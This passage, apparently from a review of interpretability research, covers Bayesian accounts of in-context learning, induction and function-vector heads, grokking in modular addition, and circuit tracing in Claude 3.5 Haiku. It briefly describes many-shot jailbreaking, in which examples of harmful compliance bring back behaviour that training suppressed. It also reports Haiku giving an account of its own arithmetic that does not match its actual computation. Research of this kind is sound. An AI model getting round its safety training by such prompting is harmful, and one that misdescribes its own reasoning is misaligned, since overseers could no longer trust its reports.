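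probability of the next right answer = [ρ·p^(kn+1) + (1−ρ)·q^(kn+1)] / [ρ·p^(kn) + (1−ρ)·q^(kn)]

Here ρ is the prior probability the model assigns to the task, before it sees any examples. The model assigns probability p to a correct answer if this is the task and q if it isn't. The constant k is how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose ρ is 0.01, p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and k is 1. Each example multiplies the odds that this is the task by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The probability of a right answer is 0.21 with no examples, 0.44 after three and 0.75 after five, and levels off at 0.8. If further training cuts the prior ρ to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, the curve keeps its shape and shifts right by a little over three examples.

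In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, and found that training lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. In small models, one training method changed p as well as the prior.

The first test used small transformers trained on artificial data from five equally common sources. All four formulas fitted the complete curves about equally well, with errors of 2.7 to 2.8 percent. When fitted to only the first 5 percent of each curve, the Bayesian formula had an error of 4.9 percent on the rest, compared with 6.2 to 11.4 percent for the others. Its fitted values of ρ were also roughly equal across the sources, as they should be if ρ represents the prior.

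The results were less clear for seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 16.0 to 16.8 percent, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues also left out the last tenth of each model's context window, where many models got worse, and none of the four formulas can describe a curve that rises and then falls. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also warns against inferring Bayesian behavior from good average loss.

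### How an induction head works

Transformers contain attention heads. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, it makes B more probable as the next token. It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

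1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before. The position of B now carries the information "preceded by A".
2. When A appears again, the induction head compares it with these records and gives most of its weight to the position of B, because the record there matches.
3. The induction head copies B from that position to the current one, which raises B's probability.

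For example, a story about the Dursleys might split their name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "leys" and makes "leys" more probable as the next token. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The method works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. The method should also cause some mistakes. If "Mrs" has twice come before "Dursley", the model should predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" and do worse when the word is "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on "Potter" in such a passage, from the opening of a Harry Potter book, rose at the stage of training when induction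 heads formed.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of copying the token that followed the previous A. An early head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. As with Cummins's two multiplying machines, we cannot tell which method the network uses just from seeing that it copies correctly.

Induction heads may also do more than copy exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can give some weight to partial matches when its attention is less sharply focused. This resembles the smoothing older language models used when a sequence of words was too rare in the training data for its counts to be reliable.

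### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined a model's in-context learning score as the difference between its losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, and tracked this score in 34 models at many points in training.

In models with at least two layers, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. The training curve also had a small bump, where loss briefly fell unusually fast. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

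These changes could have had a common cause. The models might have just learned to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test their explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that each head could match on a mixture of a token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now improve too and deeper models should improve sooner, and both happened. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, though an imperfect one, because the change could also help other computations that use the previous token.

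Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models, a method called ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. These layers make ablations harder to interpret, because in-context learning could depend on interactions between the two kinds of layer. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models.

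The evidence for large models consists partly of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random tokens also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier items of the right type.

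Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They rated it strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational in large models.

The in-context learning score settled at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, even though larger models are usually much better at few-shot tasks, in which the prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. The score therefore probably missed much of what people mean by in-context learning.

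### Heads that carry the task

Later researchers found another group of heads that matter for few-shot tasks. When a prompt contains several words paired with their opposites, the outputs of these heads add up to a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) explains that inserting this vector into a prompt with no examples can make the model produce opposites.

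In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

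Few heads ranked in the top 2 percent for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the models none did. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing the top induction heads could also remove function-vector heads that the model was using for the task. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

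They removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads did. But on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

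The 2022 account was right about much of the measure it used, but its claim was wrong for few-shot tasks in large models. Model size was part of the reason, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot tasks in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) supports this division. It repeated the ablations on three models with a 3-billion-parameter design, and function-vector heads again mattered more for few-shot tasks. Removing induction heads did steadily more damage at later positions in the text, as expected if longer texts contain more to copy. But the two models that reused layers, one by copying blocks of layers during training and the other by running the same block twice, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

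Function-vector heads also leave part of in-context learning unexplained. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found that some heads that respond to the demonstrated task make the right answer less likely. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many, and scores it by how well it restores performance on the task when the examples are missing. This score measures the information the heads carry, but not how they compute it from the examples.

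Induction heads remain important for some tasks. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them hurt models' ability to recall items in order more than removing random heads did. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance without their induction heads, while a 3-billion-parameter model still did somewhat better.

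### Does copying have to come first?

Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, while none had changed in the other direction. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might be a step toward function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance, which fits poorly with another explanation they considered, that function-vector heads simply combine induction with something else.

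Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by changing what models were trained to predict. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. This left little training signal for copying, and by the end of training the model was 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

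The altered model no longer showed the bump, but it was still capable of few-shot learning, and function-vector heads still formed and contributed to it. On 34 tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and capitals, the altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6. Some prompts contained the right answer by chance, as the answer to another example. Without those prompts, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1.

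This is good evidence against the idea that models must go through an abrupt induction stage before they can learn tasks from examples. The result doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction, because the altered model still had one head that scored highly on the induction test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Accuracy was also low on many of the tasks, so larger models might behave differently.

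There is even a scaling law for when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

N = 574,000·B^0.63·C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens before the heads appear, B is the number of passages per training update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling B means the heads appear after about 55 percent more tokens but 23 percent fewer updates. The correlation between the fitted and measured values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

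The formula only describes when the heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often pairs of tokens repeated within a passage. The heads did not form when only 30 percent of passages contained such repetitions, or when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. This makes sense because the heads have nothing to copy without repeated pairs. The copying mechanism helps explain where the formula stops working, but not why its exponents are 0.63 and 0.38.

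### Predicting behavior from a trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the behavior of small transformers without examining their internals. They used rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best solution to a problem given the learner's limits.

In one of the three artificial tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. The training data comes from a fixed number of urns, D, each with its own mix of colors. Two strategies work well. The memorizing strategy is to work out which of the D urns the balls came from and predict from that urn's mix. The generalizing strategy is mostly to count the colors so far, which also works for new urns.

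Suppose training used only two urns, one 90 percent red and the other 10 percent red. After 55 red balls in 100 draws from a new urn, the memorizing strategy assigns nearly all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball a 90 percent chance of being red. The generalizing strategy gives about 55 percent. Memorizing is more accurate on the training urns, but it is more complex because it has to store every urn's mix.

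Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network balances accuracy against complexity. They give the memorizing strategy a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and the generalizing strategy the rest, with

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that strategy is. Complexity is estimated from the compressed size of each strategy's code and data, raised to a power β. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behavior.

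Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalizes. With more training the first term grows, and the network switches to memorizing when

N = (ΔK/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes the switch take four times as much training. Adding urns increases the extra complexity of memorizing, so the switch should come later. This explains why networks can lose the ability to handle new tasks as training continues and why more varied training helps preserve it, both of which had puzzled researchers.

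With three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the formula explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions on a regression task, and it did almost as well on the other tasks. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

### Whether the trade-off explains

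This account passes several of the tests for an explanation. It implies what would happen if someone changed the number of training tasks or the length of training, and it gives a reason for the switch, which a curve fitted to the same results would not. In Marr's terms, it describes the problem the network solves and why a particular solution is a good one. It does not describe the network's procedure, which could be to compute both strategies and average them, or to do something quite different that gives similar answers.

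The weakest part is the measure of complexity. A strategy whose code compresses well could still be hard for a transformer to learn, and Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple relation between code length and learning difficulty a crucial limitation. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula accounted for this with a lower β, but that β was fitted to the wider networks. A network's design matters too. On an image task, Kapl and colleagues found that their networks with reused layers kept more of their in-context ability than a standard network of the same depth. The trade-off doesn't predict this result, though different constants might fit it.

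The account also needs a list of possible strategies. Two strategies were enough for these tasks, but *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four for sequences in which order matters, and nobody has a list for ordinary text. The account therefore explains well why these small networks switch strategies, but it does not yet explain why a large language model can translate from examples.

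Rational analysis and mechanism can also fit together. Aoyama and colleagues describe work by Edelman and others on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The best prediction comes from counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and a network can do this with an induction head that attends to all of them. Here one account gives the reason for a prediction and the other gives the method. The three accounts otherwise cover mostly different interventions:

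| Change | Bayesian curve | Induction heads | Rational trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples to the prompt | The right answer becomes more probable, up to a limit | Repeated patterns become easier to continue | The network gets better evidence about the current task |
| Lower the prior for a behavior | It takes more examples to bring the behavior back | No prediction | No prediction |
| Use only one ordinary layer | No prediction | Little in-context learning by the loss measure | No prediction |
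| Train on more varied tasks | No prediction | No prediction | The switch to memorizing comes later |
| Remove induction heads | No prediction | Later tokens become harder to predict | No prediction |

The Bayesian curve extrapolated best on artificial data but had no clear advantage on real models. The trade-off made the most precise predictions, but only for small networks on artificial tasks. The induction-head account correctly predicted the effects of changing the network and of removing heads in small models, but it failed when researchers extended it to few-shot tasks in larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt could discover that failure because the account identifies particular heads, which they could remove. The other two accounts cannot be tested this way because they do not refer to any part of the network.

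## How a small network learned modular addition

Induction heads account for only part of what a language model does with its prompt. Researchers have come much closer to explaining the whole of a tiny transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

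### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. Each number was a separate symbol, so a network could learn only from the examples that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, a network trained on half the table got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to master it. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

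The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose more or less together. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training, more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training.

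Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network soon memorized these sums, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 percent at around 10,000 passes. The researchers then worked out how the trained network was adding.

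### Turning numbers into angles

The network places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the last, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Adding 5 and 4 means adding their angles, which gives 462.9 degrees, or a full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, so the answer is 2, which is correct because 9 is 2 more than 7.

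The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that it combines them using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and a similar one for the sine. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors score 0.62 with a modulus of 7 and 0.998 with a modulus of 113, which is too close to be reliable. So the network repeats the calculation on several circles. At frequency 2 each number is twice as far round as at frequency 1, and at frequency 3 it is three times as far. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while the scores of wrong answers tend to cancel out:

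| Possible answer to 5 + 4 (modulo 7) | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Nanda's network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and the numbers just above and below it would score −1.97. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies arise in two-layer networks. During training, one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and which one depends on the neuron's random initial weights.

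### Removing the frequencies

Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed waves of a single frequency. To test whether those waves were a side effect of some other method, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency didn't raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, presumably because remnants of the memorized answers were only adding noise.

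They also removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. The account does well on Woodward's test because it correctly identifies both the changes that ruin the network's performance and many that don't.

### Progress before the jump

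Nanda and colleagues used these removals to track how the circuit developed during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training examples without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was gradually replacing its memorized answers with the circuit. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the third stage, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the remaining memorization.

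This resembles the argument that smooth improvement can lie behind sudden jumps in language models' scores, but here the smooth measures come from knowing the mechanism. That is also an important limitation, because Nanda and colleagues could calculate either measure only after learning which five frequencies the finished network used. They also acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

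### Two competing circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why a network would change its method after getting every training example right. They propose that it contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, which differ in efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training keeps rewarding the network for being more confident in right answers, which requires larger weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit.

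Unlike a circuit that adds, a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples, and adding more efficient above it. Grokking happens above that number if the network learns to memorize faster than it learns to add. In the urn experiments, the order was reversed because memorizing was slower to learn.

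Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With more examples, memorizing takes larger weights but adding does not | They compared networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, with networks that had learned to add | Confirmed, though results varied a lot between random seeds |
| A network that has generalized will stop doing so if it continues training on too few examples ("ungrokking") | They trained networks on the whole table and then on parts of it | Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the rest fell sharply to almost zero |
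| The strength of weight decay won't affect how much ability is lost | They repeated the ungrokking test with different strengths | The curves almost overlapped |
| Near the critical number, a network may generalize only partly ("semi-grokking") | They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples | At least 6 clearly ended up generalizing partly, including one with 83 percent accuracy |

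Nobody had reported ungrokking before. Networks often forget old material when they learn something new, but these lost an ability when researchers removed training examples and added nothing new. The third prediction is also impressive, because someone without the theory might well expect stronger weight decay to protect the generalizing circuit. The fourth is weaker evidence, because the theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partly successful networks would have generalized fully with more training.

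The theory implies that a critical number of examples exists, but researchers have to find that number by experiment. The theory also depends on weight decay, but Power's million-step run didn't use any. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training without weight decay still tends toward efficient circuits, but less strongly. They didn't test this, and they don't know why the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

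### Disagreement over the algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The line from the center through that midpoint identifies the answer, but the midpoint gets closer to the center as the two positions get further apart. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish them even though their sums differ.

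A network using the Pizza algorithm should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with fixed attention, which couldn't adjust how much weight it gave each number. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The drop in confidence is a side effect of the algorithm that revealed which method the network used, as a side effect did with Cummins's two multiplying machines.

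Strengthening attention seemed to switch networks from Pizza to Clock. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, so many networks may have used neither algorithm. Zhong and colleagues left the networks without such circles mostly unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more general algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. Similarly, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they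 trained followed this pattern closely.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that networks ever learn the Clock algorithm. They downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and found that it computed midpoints, just as the Pizza network did. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how the network combines its two numbers, but right about the circles and which frequencies matter. The removals had shown which frequencies the network needed, but not how it combined the numbers at each one.

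### The same method on other tasks

Power and colleagues had pointed out that, for a network given numbers only as separate symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same task as adding numbers modulo one less than that prime. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6.

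Researchers had thought that networks used a different, messier method for multiplication, because their number representations seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are ordered by their exponents, and that the network converts multiplication into addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that added numbers shown as pictures.

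### Predicting the solution before training

Nanda and colleagues could identify the frequencies only after training. Before training their network, Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculated part of what it would learn (*Grokking as a Subspace Search*, 2026). Their main task was combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120, so a table of the results for every ordered pair has 14,400 entries. The network trained on 40 percent of the entries.

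The network's representations of the 120 rearrangements can vary in 120 independent ways, or dimensions. Jeong and colleagues calculated from the symmetries of the table that 16 of these dimensions are enough, although two sets of 16 would work equally well. They call such a set the right subspace. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosines and sines of positions on a circle.

Restricting a network's representations to the right subspace cut the typical number of steps before it generalized from 64,050 to 150. Networks restricted to a random subspace of the same size couldn't even learn the training examples. Unrestricted networks also moved toward the right subspace during training. By the end, that subspace typically contained 90.5 percent of their representations, measured by squared size, while 13.3 percent would be expected by chance.

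Jeong and colleagues also predicted how well networks would do without the right subspace. Suppose a network adding modulo 12 can tell numbers apart only by their remainders when divided by 3. It can work out the answer's remainder, but it has to guess among four numbers, so it can't be right more than a quarter of the time. In 163 versions of this test, accuracy leveled off an average of 3 percent from the calculated limit. In one version, the calculated limit was 149 correct answers out of 8,640, and all ten networks got 149. These results are less surprising than they look, because no network could do better with inputs it can't tell apart. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the delay is a search for the right subspace.

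Predicting when a network would generalize was harder. Jeong and colleagues registered five possible formulas for how the delay depends on how close a network starts to the right subspace. They fitted the best one to networks with an artificial head start, and it predicted that networks without one would typically generalize after 63,158 steps. These networks typically took 64,050 steps, so the prediction was off by 1.4 percent, while the other formulas were off by at least 29 percent. But the best formula's exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4 with a different set of random seeds, and individual networks took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. The formula can predict a typical delay on a task researchers have already studied, but not the delay on a new task or in a particular run.

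So they can predict before the first training step what the network will learn, about 64,000 steps before it typically generalizes. The prediction is less specific for modular addition. With a modulus of 113, all 56 frequencies are equally good by their criterion, so the criterion couldn't have identified the five that Nanda's network used. They shortened the delay for twelve groups (mathematical systems like the rearrangements) with up to 720 elements. But the right subspace is undefined for tasks without this kind of structure, including most of what language models do.

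### Whether small cases matter

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question whether grokking deserves so much attention. It appears mostly in small artificial tasks and tends to weaken with more data, and attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. They argue that explaining something with no practical consequences may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, unless the explanation improves broader theories of how networks learn. To show how easy it is to invent an explanation after the fact, they counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters and found that the count closely tracked test accuracy during grokking.

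The prime-number theory is clearly worse than the accounts from Nanda's and Varma's teams, which correctly predicted the effects of removing frequencies and training examples. But predicting modular addition well doesn't answer the main objection, which is about whether the accounts are useful elsewhere. Some of Jeong's results support that objection. When their networks updated after small batches of examples, as language models do, they memorized and generalized at almost the same time, so there was no long delay to explain.

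Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that grokking research has had some wider benefits. It encouraged researchers to look for steady progress behind sudden jumps and led to a more stable version of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It compares grammar questions whose phrases appeared in the training text with those whose phrases did not. This is a looser test than modular addition, because a model may have learned the grammatical rule from other phrases.

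Small cases show what a full explanation looks like. For modular addition, researchers can follow the calculation from input to output, identify the parts that matter, and explain why training favors that method and when it won't. Nobody has explained a large language model nearly this well, and the comparison makes it easier to see what is missing. Even the small case is difficult, and researchers still disagree about one step in a network with a single layer.

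The circuits found in small networks may not carry over to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and others on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" using the same base-10 addition circuit it uses for ordinary sums. This circuit is compact, as in the small networks, but someone who had studied only those networks might have expected a separate circle of 12 for months and another of 7 for days.

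## Circuit tracing in full-size language models

Unlike the one-layer network that learned only modular addition, a commercial language model has many layers and thousands of abilities, and nobody knows in advance which computations to look for. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

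### How the method works

Tracing a computation neuron by neuron rarely works, because a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things. Circuit tracing avoids this by studying a more readable substitute:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the layers' outputs using units called features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, but training penalizes it for using many at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".
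2. They fit the substitute to one prompt. They hold the model's attention fixed at the weights it gave each token on that prompt, and they add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature influences each later one. The result is an attribution graph, which they prune to the most important features and simplify by grouping similar features by hand.
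4. They change some of those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

One feature's influence on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. With attention held fixed, these influences add up. For example, if a feature becomes active when its input passes 4, and two earlier features contribute 3 and 2, the total of 5 activates it. According to the graph, removing either earlier feature would turn the later one off.

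After the second step, the error nodes guarantee that the substitute's output exactly matches the model's, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. That evidence comes from the fourth step. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them, which makes the test more demanding. But Ameisen and colleagues usually tried each change at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

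### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows an approximate calculation and an exact one running in parallel. In the approximate calculation, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the exact one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

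Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the "6 plus 9" step is necessary. A feature's input adds a part that depends on the first number to a part that depends on the second, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, their totals would exceed twice the threshold. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four parts, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect in a single step that a sum is 5.

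To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features in the original model, setting each to the negative of its usual value:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | The exact calculation was disrupted, the approximate one mostly survived, and the model answered 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | The model answered 91 |
| "6 plus 9" | The model's answers spread over a range of about 5 |
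| Approximate sizes of the two numbers | The approximate calculation was disrupted and the exact one survived |
| Sum ends in 95 | The model's answers spread over a wider range |

The graph correctly indicated which calculation each change would disrupt, but was less reliable for predicting exact answers. The model's answer of 98 is consistent with adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

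Some of what researchers learned from small networks seems to apply to full-size language models. Working out the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. Ameisen and colleagues describe work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which is consistent with the Clock algorithm. But some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit such a pattern. The small networks' task didn't require features like these, since numbers on a circle have no size.

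Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for this exchange contained the same approximate and exact features as before. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step, but the calculations that the interventions confirmed don't include one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do addition through a separate process. If so, it would probably describe the school method regardless of how it got the answer.

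### Predictions on other prompts

Each graph covers a single prompt, so much of its value depends on whether the same features have the same function in other prompts. The "6 plus 9" feature does the same addition in other contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in tables of astronomical measurements, a spreadsheet of costs, and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. A volume's year is therefore 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998, as their account implies.

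Another successful prediction concerned the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed the model first activating features for Texas and then combining them with features for capitals to get Austin, although there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

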